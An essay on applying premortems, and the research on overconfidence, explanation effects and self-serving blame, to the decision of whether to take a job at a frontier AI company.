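# Premortems and invited critics as tests of one's own decision to work on frontier AI

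## What is a premortem, and why run one on a job decision?

A premortem is an exercise in which people assume that a plan has already failed and write down why. The American psychologist Gary Klein devised it for project teams, who mostly run it on things like software and product launches. Someone who is fairly sure of accepting an offer from a frontier AI company can test that decision the same way. Like a project plan, the decision rests on guesses about how other people will behave, and it can fail for reasons that somebody could have named beforehand.

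Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. People who argue about whether to work at one tend to sort the jobs into capabilities work, which makes AI systems more able, and safety work, which is meant to make them less dangerous. Designing a larger training run is capabilities work, and checking a model for dangerous behaviour before its release is safety work. But one project can be both. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it easier to control and also easier to sell, and the sales help pay for a more able successor. So a candidate cannot tell from a job title whether the work will do good, and has to rely on her own judgement, which a premortem is supposed to test.

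### Klein's procedure

Klein set the method out in a book, *The Power of Intuition* (2003), and then more briefly in the *Harvard Business Review*, in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007). The US National Weather Service (NWS) adapted the book's version into a handout for its own staff, *The Pre-Mortem*. Put together, the steps are these:

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan. People who do not know the plan should not attempt the exercise.
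2. The leader announces that the project has failed. In the handout he claims to have looked into a crystal ball and seen a disaster so embarrassing that the team members no longer speak to one another. The ball was too cheap to show the cause.
3. Everyone writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure. The handout allows three minutes. Klein particularly wants the reasons that people would normally keep to themselves as impolitic.
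4. Each person reads out one reason, beginning with the project manager, and the turn goes round the room until the lists run out.
5. The project manager reviews the combined list for ways to strengthen the plan. The handout tells the team to deal with the two or three worst items, to hold another meeting about the rest, and to take the list out again every three or four months.

In a premortem, you imagine that your plan has already gone wrong and explain what happened, whereas in an ordinary review you consider what might go wrong. Klein calls this prospective hindsight, which means explaining a future event as if it had already happened, and he credits it with a 30% gain in people's ability to identify reasons for outcomes. According to the NWS handout, most people do worry about their plans, but they still assume the plan will basically work, which limits the problems they think of.

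Klein's best example concerns a project to give state-of-the-art algorithms to military air-campaign planners. One team member had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting. In the premortem, he volunteered that one of the algorithms would not fit easily on certain laptops used in the field, so the software would take hours to run when users needed quick answers. He thought the project was impractical unless someone found a workaround. The algorithm's developers had already built a powerful shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team added the shortcut, and according to Klein the project went on to be highly successful.

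The participants already knew about both the flaw and its fix, so the premortem here worked by getting them to say so. This is also a success story told by the method's inventor, who doesn't report how often a premortem finds nothing or raises a worry that would never have come true.

### Overconfidence and calibration

The handout recommends premortems as a guard against overconfidence, which means being surer of a judgement than its accuracy warrants. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Suppose a woman makes twenty predictions about her working life (that she will get on with a new manager, that a project will finish by June) and says she is 90% sure of each. If eighteen come true, she is well calibrated. If only thirteen do, she is overconfident, because she was right 65% of the time, 25 percentage points below her stated confidence.

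Some gap between confidence and accuracy is normal. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, cites a review of several hundred studies in which the average gap was 15 points, such as being 70% confident but right 55% of the time. Its report also uses hypothetical numbers to show how a premortem might help. A team that starts out 90% sure of success and then lists ten serious, plausible risks can no longer honestly say 90%, and might come down to 70%.

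Calibration can only be measured over many judgements, though, not from a single job decision. If the woman is 90% sure that a job is right for her and it goes badly, this may be the one time in ten she should expect to be wrong. It is more useful to ask whether she is deciding under conditions in which people's confidence tends to be reliable.

The Behavioural Insights Team contrasts doctors with weather forecasters. Nine physicians made over 1,500 judgements about whether patients had pneumonia, and when they were 80% sure, they were right only about 20% of the time. When American forecasters gave an 80% chance of rain, it rained 80% of the time. The team attributes the difference to feedback, because forecasters make thousands of predictions and often learn the result within hours. I would not rely on this comparison alone, since doctors also have good reason to err towards suspecting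 pneumonia, but the point about feedback fits with what Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly in *Strategic decisions*. Klein said that trusting an intuition requires a somewhat predictable situation and a person who has had the chance to learn from earlier judgements. Kahneman was more wary than Klein of intuition about problems that are unique or nearly so.

The decision to take a frontier AI job meets both conditions poorly. Few people make this choice more than once or twice. It may take years to learn whether a piece of safety research made anything safer, and by then hundreds of other people will have affected the result. The person will see how the job went, but not what would have happened had she chosen otherwise, including who would have filled the post in her place.

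Pay can also bias the decision. Anthropic's staff costs came to $1.7 billion in a single quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month, as Kabir (2026) reported in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Stock awards at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee when it had roughly 4,000 employees, according to a *Wall Street Journal* figure relayed by NDTV Profit in *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. These are averages, and a particular offer may be far below them. High pay is no evidence that a job is a bad idea, but it makes taking the job a much more welcome conclusion than turning it down, and someone who wants a conclusion to be true has less reason to look for its faults.

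A sense of mission can have the same effect less noticeably. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that people feel confident when they can construct a simple and coherent story, however poorly grounded it is. "I am going there to make this technology safe" and "nobody decent should work there" are both stories of that kind. A candidate whose friends all disapprove of the industry may find refusing just as comfortable, and be just as sure of it.

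### How an early leaning distorts later information

Research on choice suggests that a candidate who knows all this and resolves to weigh each new fact on its merits may still struggle to do so. In *When deciding creates overconfidence*, Boyle, Russo and Kim (2025) studied information distortion, a bias towards reading new information as favouring whichever option is already ahead. They recruited entrepreneurs at networking meetings in Korea and the United States and offered each one a hypothetical venture, either a laundry additive for sportswear or a corn-based laminate for furniture. Every participant read an introduction and then four items on matters such as production and market size. The researchers had written and pretested each of the four to favour neither accepting nor rejecting the venture.

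After each of the four items, participants rated how attractive it made the venture on a scale from 1 to 9, with 5 as neutral. They also estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that they would eventually commit. The distortion score is the rating's distance from 5, positive if the rating favours the option the participant is leaning towards and negative if it favours the other. A neutral item rated 7 therefore scores +2 for someone leaning towards acceptance and −2 for someone leaning towards rejection.

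The analysis included 68 of the 99 entrepreneurs. Some of the others had found the venture unrealistic or had never leaned either way, and 12 had said they were completely certain after the introduction alone, though they knew more information was coming. Among the 68, the average distortion was 1.43 out of a possible 4, or 35% of the range. Confidence in the leading option rose from 31.47 to 53.09 on a scale from 0 (no leaning) to 100 (certainty). That is roughly a move from 66% sure to 77% sure, although the information was meant to justify no change. The surer people were before an item, the more they distorted it, and those who distorted more also gained more confidence. Boyle and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which confidence and distortion reinforce each other. When asked whether they had judged the information without bias, participants gave answers that were almost uncorrelated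 with their measured distortion (−0.04).

I see two reasons to discount the result somewhat. Participants were predicting their own eventual choice, and they should grow more confident in that prediction as they read, because each neutral page leaves fewer pages that could bring bad news. Also, an item that is neutral on average may be good news to a particular entrepreneur because of something she knows about shops or laminates. Neither point easily explains the link between a person's confidence before an item and the slant of her reading of it, but the rise of 21.6 points is probably an upper estimate of the effect of distortion.

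The cycle could lead to either decision, and entrepreneurs who rejected the venture ended about as confident as those who accepted it. Of 29 people who clearly accepted, 27 had leaned that way from the first page, and hardly any of them wavered. But the 15 who clearly rejected it changed their leaning at half of the opportunities they had.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, ran a similar test with job offers instead of ventures. Eighty students rated how much they cared about things like commute, office, holidays and salary, and later chose between two department-store chains. One offered a short commute and a private office, and the other offered more pay and more time off. Adding one attribute, a lively or dull location, was enough to sway most of them. Students who chose the short commute and private office then gave both more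 weight than the other students did, although the two groups had not differed reliably on either beforehand. Average confidence was above 4 out of 5.

In a second experiment, with 80 more students, Simon and colleagues left out the location and told participants to hold off deciding because a corporation might buy out one of the chains. Among those who went on to choose the better-paid job, the ratings had already shifted in its favour during the wait. Among those who chose the other job, the shift at that stage was too small to draw a conclusion from. The evidence is limited, since this second result was mixed and the participants were undergraduates choosing imaginary jobs for course credit, but it suggests that what a candidate says she values in a job may partly result from the offer she is leaning towards.

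Real job seekers show something like it. Swider (2012), in *Applicant Attitudes across the Recruitment Process*, tracked applicants through a five-month recruitment season and found that they favoured the employer they finally chose from the very start on some measures, and after little more than three weeks on others. That employer may simply have looked better from the beginning, but in later work with Laurens Steed, described in *Trying to choose which job you should take* (Alsup, 2022), Swider found that the initial preference also coloured how applicants interpreted what they learned about their offers. He therefore advises recruiters to become the candidate's favourite as early as possible, because she will discount the good points of other employers.

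Reading widely only partly protects against bias toward the option one already prefers. In the three studies of *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation*, people looked for a balance of positive and negative information but then judged it in favour of the option they preferred. Memory is not much help either. *Positive Illusions* (2005) describes two year-long studies of graduating students looking for work, who believed their preferences had been more consistent than their earlier answers showed. Students with this illusion were happier with the outcome and got more offers, so it is not obviously bad to have. But a candidate who wants to know whether her reasons have shifted needs to have written them down before the offer came.

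Researchers disagree about whether just knowing about the bias helps. Swider thinks awareness can reduce it slightly. Boyle and colleagues think warnings do little, because people do not notice the distortion as it happens, so they prefer procedures. One is to gather all the information before judging any of it, which recruitment rarely allows. Another is to argue deliberately against the leading option, which is similar to a premortem.

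### What a lone candidate lacks

Klein designed the exercise for people who share a plan and are afraid to criticise it. At a class he taught in 2022, he let the audience study the day's agenda and then invited comments. McDermott, a MITRE researcher who was there, recalls that nobody spoke. When Klein asked who had privately questioned the agenda, hands shot up, including hers. A premortem gets round this reluctance by asking people to assume the project has already failed, so that they impress others by giving the best explanation of why.

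Someone deciding alone about a job has no manager to offend, so this part of the method does little for her. She also can't draw on other people's knowledge. The man who spoke up about the laptops knew something the leader did not, but a candidate writing by herself for three minutes has only her own knowledge, and what she knows about the company comes largely from people who are trying to hire her. This makes it hard to meet the requirement that participants know the plan first. She does keep the change of tense. Kahneman, asked by McKinsey Quarterly whether individuals can rid themselves of bias, said he was "really not optimistic", and that almost the only way to learn was by criticising other people's decisions.

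He also guessed that a premortem on a plan about to be adopted will generally not lead people to abandon it, but will probably lead them to improve it. For a project team, that is worth half an hour. The candidate, however, can still refuse the job, and an exercise that only improved her plan would not help her decide whether to take it. It could still change which team she asks to join or what she agrees with the company before she signs. She can also run a premortem on turning the offer down, by supposing that she declined and that a few years later this too has proved a mistake.

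## What does imagining a failure do to a person's reasoning?

A candidate who runs a premortem on her own can still imagine that the failure has already happened. Klein's evidence that this helps comes from one paper, and his summary of that paper is wrong on an important point. Other research suggests that imagining the failure also makes it seem more likely, whether or not it is, and may encourage people to blame something other than themselves.

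### What the 1989 experiment measured

Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington wrote the paper, *Back to the Future* (1989). (Russo later studied the Korean and American entrepreneurs with Boyle.) They asked people to explain events, and they varied two features of the description. The event could lie in the past or in the future, and it could be certain or merely possible. In ordinary life these features come in fixed pairs, because what has happened is certain and what lies ahead usually is not. Separating them gives four ways of putting a question, which for a job offer might look like this:

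| | Certain | Uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking back | It is 2029 and you regret taking the job. Why? | It is 2029 and you may regret taking the job. Why might you? |
| Looking ahead | By 2029 you will regret taking the job. Why? | By 2029 you may regret taking the job. Why might you? |

People explaining an event they were told was certain wrote longer explanations and relied more on specific episodes than people explaining an uncertain one. Whether they looked back at the event or ahead to it mattered less. An ordinary risk review asks why a project might fail, while a premortem asks why it did fail, as if the failure had already happened. The two questions differ in both certainty and time, but certainty seems to account for most of the difference in people's explanations.

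The crystal ball in the NWS handout probably adds little. A candidate could write "this job will go badly" at the top of a page and get most of the benefit. She would lose more by softening the question to "it is 2029, so what might have gone wrong?", because that keeps the imaginary date but drops the certainty that the job went badly. This mistake is easy to make when the plan is one's own.

Klein wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 30% refers to the number of reasons, because people in the experiment who imagined that the event had certainly happened came up with about 30% more of them. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess how good the reasons were, so their results don't support the word "correctly".

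Suppose a candidate would normally think of ten reasons why a job might go wrong, four of them sound, and a premortem adds three more. If all three are far-fetched, she still has only four sound reasons, and they now make up 31% of her list instead of 40%. If one of the three is what would really have gone wrong, the premortem was well worth her time. The 1989 result is compatible with either outcome.

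The finding about specific episodes may be more useful to her than the extra reasons. She can do little with "commercial pressure" before she accepts an offer. But if she imagines that "in my second spring the launch was moved up, and my team got two weeks for tests that needed six", she can ask whether that has happened to the team she would join, who could have objected, and whether anyone did.

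The accuracy of a premortem is hard to measure, because a failure that never happens has no cause to identify. A researcher would have to collect premortems on real plans, wait, and compare the lists with what went wrong. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins also describes, avoided the wait by using a past project whose problems they already knew, a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem, and gave the teams 45 minutes to find the risks and recommend changes.

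A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. They were also better at spotting the rare, potentially catastrophic problems that the original planners had missed.

This result comes much closer to what Klein claimed, although 101 people make at most 25 teams and all of them worked on the same plan. But Gallop and Bischoff had picked a project that ran into serious unexpected problems, so the premortem teams were right to assume trouble. Teams with the same instructions would have listed problems just as readily for a project that went smoothly. The result is decent evidence that a premortem helps people find the cause of a failure that is coming. But the candidate also wants to know whether a failure is coming, and assuming one makes that harder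 to judge.

### Why an explained failure seems likelier

The explanation effect is the tendency to find an outcome more likely after explaining how it could come about. In an experiment by Sherman and colleagues (1983), described by Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), some people explained one hypothetical result of a football game and others explained the opposite result. Each group thought the result it had explained was more likely than the other group did. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, found a similar result before the 1976 American presidential election, when undergraduates who imagined Jimmy Carter winning gave him a better chance than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. The effect also appears when the comparison group explains nothing, according to Hirt and his co-author Keith Markman, who call it the explanation bias.

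Derek Koehler (1991) reviews studies of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* and proposes a reason for their results. He argues that people who set out to explain something temporarily assume it is true and then check how well it accounts for the evidence. This assumption changes how they see the problem, how they weigh the evidence, and what information they look for, and each change puts rival possibilities at a disadvantage. On this view, any task that requires people to treat a claim as true is enough to raise their confidence in it, even if they don't have to explain it.

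Someone who assumes that her job at a frontier AI company has ended badly might start by picturing the company as a place where safety staff lose arguments, though an hour earlier she had pictured good colleagues and a lot of computing power. She might then remember that two people left the team last year, which meant little to her before but now looks like a warning. She might go online and read why former employees resigned, without thinking to look for people who have stayed for five years and are content, most of whom have written nothing. By the end she would have a coherent account of a bad outcome and feel surer that it will happen. Some of what she found may be important, but she would have found something at almost any employer because she was looking for it.

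Carroll's simpler explanation is that imagining an event makes it easier to imagine again, and people judge how likely things are partly by how easily they come to mind. If he is right, a vivid premortem should distort people's estimates of failure more than a dull one, and the handout's detail about team members who no longer speak to one another is a bad idea. Koehler's explanation, which could be true alongside Carroll's, implies that a dull premortem will distort those estimates too, because assuming the failure is enough.

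Koehler's account is the more awkward one for premortems. In 1989, people gave longer and more specific explanations when told to treat the failure as certain, but on his account the same instruction makes failure seem more likely, so a candidate can't get one effect without the other. The specific episodes add to the problem. If she gives a 40% chance that the company will shorten her team's tests, a 50% chance that her manager would then leave, and a 50% chance that she would then stay and go along with it, the full story has a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Each episode she adds makes the story easier to picture but less likely to happen as written.

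### What to make of feeling less sure

It follows that she should be careful about treating a loss of confidence as a discovery about the job. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that she will regret it. She reckons there is a 40% chance that a premortem will turn up a serious fault she hadn't thought of, in which case she would raise her estimate to 45%. There is a 60% chance that it will turn up nothing new. If she is consistent, her estimate in that second case has to fall to 20%, because the two possibilities must average out to where she started:

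0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%

A premortem that worked as a test would sometimes leave a person more confident about the job. If she can predict that she will come out more worried whatever the job is like, her worry is not evidence about the job. The only evidence is the faults on her list that she can check and that turn out to be real. The same objection applies to the Behavioural Insights Team's example, in which an imaginary team's confidence in success falls from 90% to 70% after it lists ten risks. A project with a 90% chance of success would also have ten plausible risks, so listing them is not a reason to lower the estimate.

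There is still a good argument for welcoming the drop in confidence. By the time a candidate has an offer, she has usually spent weeks explaining how the job would go well. Interviewers ask what she would contribute and what she hopes to have done in a few years, and to answer she has to assume that she succeeds. By Koehler's reasoning, this has already raised her confidence, and a premortem lowers it again. But nobody has shown that the two effects are the same size. If a candidate is leaning towards refusal and has spent months explaining to friends how such jobs corrupt people, a premortem on joining may only reinforce her view. The useful premortem for her assumes that refusing was the mistake.

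Explaining more than one outcome is a standard remedy for the explanation effect, so running both premortems makes sense for anyone. Their order may matter, though. Koriat and colleagues describe a study by Hoch (1984) in which people gave reasons why a future event might happen and reasons why it might not, and whichever side they considered first had more influence on their judgement. Koriat and colleagues also cite work suggesting that people who have had to explain something hold on to their first theory. Hoch's participants judged a single event, which is not quite the same as comparing two imagined regrets, but a candidate could repeat both premortems a week later in the opposite order to see whether her answer changes.

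One of the changes Koehler describes, in what people search for and notice, can be useful later. Klein says that a premortem makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble once the project is under way, which looks like the same effect. An employee who has imagined her tests shrinking from six weeks to two will probably notice when they shrink to five. She may also read bad faith into a change that happened because the tests got faster.

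### Who gets the blame

Self-serving attribution means crediting success to oneself and blaming failure on outside causes. A student may credit a good mark to hard work and blame a bad one on unfair questions. In *Problems with Premortems* (2021), Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer tested whether people do the same with failures that have not happened yet. For example, a poker player who imagines losing might blame bad cards rather than bad play.

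They ran three preregistered studies, meaning that they filed their plans before collecting the data, and one pilot, with 2,345 people in all. In the largest, 937 people predicted results in the NBA basketball playoffs. Another 708 made fantasy football predictions, 615 set themselves a health goal, and the 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Except in the health study, participants' pay depended on how they did. After making a prediction or setting a goal, they listed at least two reasons for an imagined outcome. They then had a chance to improve their results, for instance by doing some research or changing the prediction, and they said how confident they were. (In the pilot, the researchers asked about confidence before offering that chance.)

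Each study compared three of four conditions. Some people did a premortem, in which they imagined failure. Others did what Gandhi and colleagues call a preparade, in which they imagined success, or a preflection, in which they imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad. The rest did no exercise.

People who did a premortem were less confident, particularly compared with those who did a preparade. They also gave more reasons outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and fewer related to their skill or effort. They did no more than anyone else to improve their results.

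The explanation effect predicts the first of these findings, and part of the gap may come from the preparade raising people's confidence. The second may reflect accurate judgement. If a basketball prediction fails because a star player gets injured, the injury is the cause. Comparing failure with success in the same domain deals with some of this, because luck affects both. But someone who is good at a task will usually succeed through skill and fail through bad luck, so she would be right to explain her results that way. The health study is the hardest to explain like this, since sticking to a health goal depends a good deal on the person who set it. Somebody also had to sort the reasons by whether they were within a person's control, and many, such as "I didn't see the injury coming", could go either way.

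The finding about action is a null result, so it matters whether the studies were big enough to detect a difference. If Gandhi and colleagues divided the 937 basketball predictors evenly, each group had about 312 people. That is normally enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect. But participants had only a brief chance to act, in a study that most of them presumably forgot within a week, while a candidate has more time and more reason to act.

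The blame finding is the least secure result in this section because it has had limited scrutiny. Gandhi and colleagues presented it as a poster, and the *Academy of Management Proceedings*, which collects work from a large annual management conference, lists it for 2022. Conference reviewers assess submissions, but they do not usually examine the methods as closely as a journal's referees would. No journal article appears to have followed, whereas Koehler's review and the 1989 experiment both appeared in journals. It would be a mistake to redesign the premortem based on the blame finding alone.

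It does fit some of Klein's own examples. He reports that at one very large company, an executive blamed the imaginary failure of a billion-dollar environmental project on interest waning when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency's revised policies. Both causes were outside the executives' control, and Klein mentions no change to the plan. In a different organisation, somebody said the team had run out of time to prepare its business case before a corporate review. That was a fault in the team's own schedule, and the project manager quickly revised it.

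Imagining a future date is probably not what makes people blame the situation. In the two studies of *Temporal Perspective and Attributions*, people explained successes and failures that were nearer or further away in time, including their own exam results. The distance affected how lasting they thought the causes were more than whether they attributed the results to the person or the situation. In the work by Gandhi and colleagues, the premortem group and the people who imagined success both imagined the future, but with different outcomes.

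Recognising your own part in a failure also doesn't guarantee that you will do anything about it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) reports on ten teams, with 68 members in total, working on year-long video game projects. In their premortems, the teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure and 16.7 remedies. Most of the reasons concerned things they controlled, such as how well they carried out the design, how they communicated, and whether the game had too many levels. Few teams made their game simpler when they revised their plans, even though they had identified the problem themselves and could have fixed it. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether they would have cut even less without the exercise.

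### A rule for rewriting the reasons

A candidate working alone is more like the people in the online studies than like Klein's project teams. Suppose she imagines that it is 2029 and her company has released a system she considered too dangerous. She writes that the company had to release it because competitors were about to release something similar. That may well be true, but it is also comfortable, because one cause explains the release, the shortened tests and her own silence. Tešić and Hahn cite research showing that people are readier to believe simple explanations. She is much less likely to write "I stopped objecting", though that might also be true and is the explanation she could do something about.

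She could deal with this by leaving each reason as she first wrote it and adding a second sentence whenever the subject is someone other than herself, such as the company or the government. The added sentence would begin with "I" and state what she did, or failed to do, before or after that cause appeared. It would have to describe something another person could have observed, so "I lost sight of my values" wouldn't count.

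| Reason as first written | Sentence that she adds |
| --- | --- |
| The race forced the company's hand. | I objected to the first rushed release, and by the third I had stopped objecting. |
| Management moved my team to product work. | I agreed to do it for three months and never asked for a date to go back. |
| The company refused to publish our results. | I signed the contract without asking who decides on publication. |
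| (After declining) There were hardly any safety jobs elsewhere. | I turned down the offer and then applied for only one other post. |

She should keep the left-hand column, because outside causes bear directly on whether to accept, even if she could not change them once she was there. Someone who has already made a basketball prediction can do nothing about an injury, but a candidate who thinks the race will force the company's decisions can still decide not to join. The sentences on the right are mainly about how to behave if she accepts, but they also bear on the decision if she reads down the column and finds herself giving way every time.

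Nobody has tested this rule, and it could do harm. Explaining in detail how she came to stop objecting might make her silence seem inevitable, for the reasons Koehler gives. The rule might also flatter her, because a list in which every disaster depends on what she did exaggerates the influence of one employee among thousands. Thinking "if only I had spoken up" can be as self-serving as thinking "there was nothing I could do". If she cannot honestly add a sentence to a reason, she should leave the space blank.

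Adding one more group to Gandhi and colleagues' design would be a fairly easy way to test the rule. People in that group would do a premortem and then rewrite their reasons according to the rule. If the rule works, they should list more causes within their own control than people who do an ordinary premortem, and they should also do more to improve their results. If they listed more of these causes but did no more to improve their results, they would be in the same position as the game developers.

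## Does a premortem reduce overconfidence?

People who do a premortem on a plan usually become less confident that it will work. Researchers have found this among students judging a flu lockdown and a password reset, and Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer found it in *Problems with Premortems*, mostly among people predicting sports results. But lowering someone's confidence only helps if it was too high. Some trials with people measured confidence and others measured results, but none reports how closely the two matched.

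### A flu lockdown and a password reset

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, had 178 university students evaluate a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu under one of five conditions: a premortem, a list of pros and cons, a list of cons only, a critique, or a control. According to Collins, confidence in the plan fell about twice as far after a premortem as after either kind of list. Confidence rose again after the students wrote solutions, and it rose most in the premortem group.

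A list of pros and cons is a sensible comparison because many people deciding about a job would write one. It had about the same effect as a list of cons alone, so listing the plan's merits seems to have done little to reassure anyone. The cons-only list is more useful for explaining why the premortem works. Students who wrote one also looked only for faults, yet their confidence fell only about half as much as it did after a premortem. Looking for faults therefore can't be the whole explanation. The rest is probably the instruction to treat the failure as certain, which also drew longer explanations from people in Mitchell, Russo and Pennington's 1989 experiment. Veinott and colleagues credit both the certainty and the focus on failure.

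"About twice" is a rough figure. If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 36 students, and two methods would have to differ by roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals differ) for the study to have a good chance of detecting the difference. One of the three researchers also invented the technique. Students may have tried to be consistent, since someone who has just spent several minutes explaining why a plan failed might feel foolish giving it 85 out of 100, whatever she thinks of it.

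In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott ran two more experiments at Michigan Technological University, with a much simpler plan. They asked students to imagine an email from the university's IT department saying there might have been a security breach and they had five days to change their password or lose access to the network. Students rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the plan would succeed and how well they understood it. Then they did one of the exercises and rated both again.

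In one experiment, 53 students each did a premortem, explained why the plan had completely succeeded, or did a filler task. Confidence fell most among those who did the premortem, with an effect size of d = 0.81. This means the averages of two groups were 0.81 standard deviations apart, enough to put about 79% of one group beyond the average of the other. But three equal groups would have had only about 18 students each, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1, which is negligible, to 1.5, which is very large.

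The students who imagined success did not end up reliably more confident than those who did the filler task. This result doesn't support the argument that a premortem offsets the confidence a candidate has gained from her interviews. It doesn't rule the argument out either, because the groups were too small to exclude a moderate rise in confidence, and a few minutes with an email are hardly comparable with weeks of interviews.

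Students' ratings of how well they understood the plan changed in a similar way to their confidence, but the result was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.077). If the effect is real, it may be more useful to a candidate than a vague loss of confidence in the company. Finding out that she can't say who decides when her team's tests are finished gives her something to ask about.

The other experiment matters more to a lone candidate, because it compared 43 students who did a premortem either individually or in groups. Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence or understanding, and took this as a sign that working in a group does no harm. The study is far too small to show that a candidate loses nothing by working alone. With 21 or 22 people on each side, it would have missed a difference of 0.81 standard deviations about one time in four, and a difference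 of half a standard deviation, which would matter a good deal in practice, about two times in three.

Groups also had little to add to this material, because everyone at a university knows about the same amount about changing a password. Klein's air-campaign team, by contrast, gained by pooling what different members knew. Other laboratory work at Michigan Tech used a complex and unfamiliar plan with 82 participants, and groups came up with more solutions than individuals did.

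The same work compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise. On the unfamiliar plan, people listed more reasons for failure when they did a premortem. But when 72 people evaluated their own group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions, although in different categories. A candidate judging her own plan is closer to the second case, so a premortem may raise different worries than a worst-case exercise would, but not more of them.

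### What people find and do

Some trials measured performance rather than confidence. *Premortem light* (2016) describes 48 trainee army officers at Michigan Tech who attempted six unfamiliar field challenges in small teams. Each team did a shortened premortem before half of the challenges and checked its plan in its usual way before the others. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and made fewer errors, and the course took no longer overall.

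This is among the best evidence for the technique, because the cadets carried out their plans. Each team served as its own comparison, so one unusually good team could not have produced the result. The design may have hidden part of the benefit, since a team that has learned to imagine failing may keep doing it unprompted. The trial is evidence that a premortem can help people carry out a plan, which fits Kahneman's guess that it mostly improves plans. But because the cadets were going to attempt every challenge anyway, the trial didn't test whether a premortem helps people recognise a plan they should drop.

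Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) also judged teams by what they produced in the torpedo experiment, reported in *How to catch a black swan*. Besides scoring the risks, the expert panel rated each team's proposed changes to the plan for creativity and usefulness, and the premortem teams did better on those too. Observers counted how often people in each session offered new ideas, built on other people's, brought in a different perspective or criticised a suggestion. Gallop's dissertation on the same work, also called *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the premortem was superior in three of its hypothesis tests, so the advantage probably did not extend to everything he measured.

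*Team Performance and Reducing Risk* (Dickinson, 2018), a business-school project, summarises two further studies. In one, Trotman and colleagues asked 111 auditors from a large accounting firm to think of ways fraud might have occurred. Those who did a premortem came up with more and better possibilities than those who brainstormed. In the other, Luth and colleagues followed 187 undergraduates in six classes and found that premortems helped team members see things from one another's point of view throughout the semester, and that the teams took steps to improve their results.

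Gandhi and colleagues saw no such extra effort, but the online participants did not have a whole semester or teammates to answer to, as the undergraduates did. A candidate has the time but often no teammates, so it is hard to say which group she resembles more.

Dickinson says these few studies, together with the flu and torpedo trials, made up most of the research since Klein's 2007 article. When he searched for the technique on Google in March 2018, he got 278,000 results.

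There is also some evidence from working projects. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems carried out over almost eight years at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. It concluded that the technique had made project teams much better at identifying risks. Unlike the password email, these projects had real budgets. But identifying more risks is useful only if some of them matter, and the reviewers belonged to an industry that already used the technique and was promoting it as a best practice.

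### When lower confidence is an improvement

Testing whether a premortem makes people better calibrated requires asking them for probabilities and comparing those with what happens. The students who judged the lockdown and the password reset gave ratings, but there was no result to compare them with. Researchers measured how well the cadets and the torpedo teams performed, but not how confident they were. Gandhi and colleagues came closest to having both confidence and results, since basketball predictions can be checked against the outcome. But their poster doesn't report whether the less confident predictions were more accurate. Someone could probably work that out with the data from those studies.

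Suppose 100 people accept job offers, each 85% sure of being glad a year later that they did. If 60 turn out to be glad, they were overconfident by 25 points, and a premortem that had lowered everyone's confidence to 65% would have cut the gap to 5 points. If 90 turn out to be glad, they were underconfident by 5 points, and the same premortem would have widened the gap to 25. Researchers who measured only confidence would have seen a 20-point drop in both cases and counted it as a success.

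Even if the 100 people were overconfident, a lower average may not help any one of them to decide. The Brier score, a standard measure of how good a set of probabilities is, makes this clearer. It counts a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0, squares the distance between each person's stated probability and the outcome, and averages the squares. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If 60 of the 100 people turn out to be glad, the scores could look like this:

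| What people say | Average confidence | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone says 85% (no premortem) | 85% | 0.303 |
| Everyone drops to 65% | 65% | 0.243 |
| The 60 who will be glad say 80%, and the other 40 say 45% | 66% | 0.105 |

If everyone has to give the same answer, the best figure is 60%, which scores 0.24. Their average confidence would then be right, but they would have no idea which of them should turn the job down. In the last row, the average drops by almost the same amount, but most of the drop is among people who will regret accepting, and the score is less than half as large. A candidate needs a premortem that would produce the last row. The trials of confidence can't show whether she would get one, because they report how far a group's confidence fell but not whether it fell more among people who were wrong.

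If a premortem only lowers everyone's confidence by a similar amount, a candidate could do the same in a few seconds by subtracting a fixed number of points from her estimate. The review that the Behavioural Insights Team cited found that people were on average 15 points too confident, so she could subtract 15. A premortem has to do better than that to justify even half an hour, and none of the trials included a group that only subtracted a fixed number of points.

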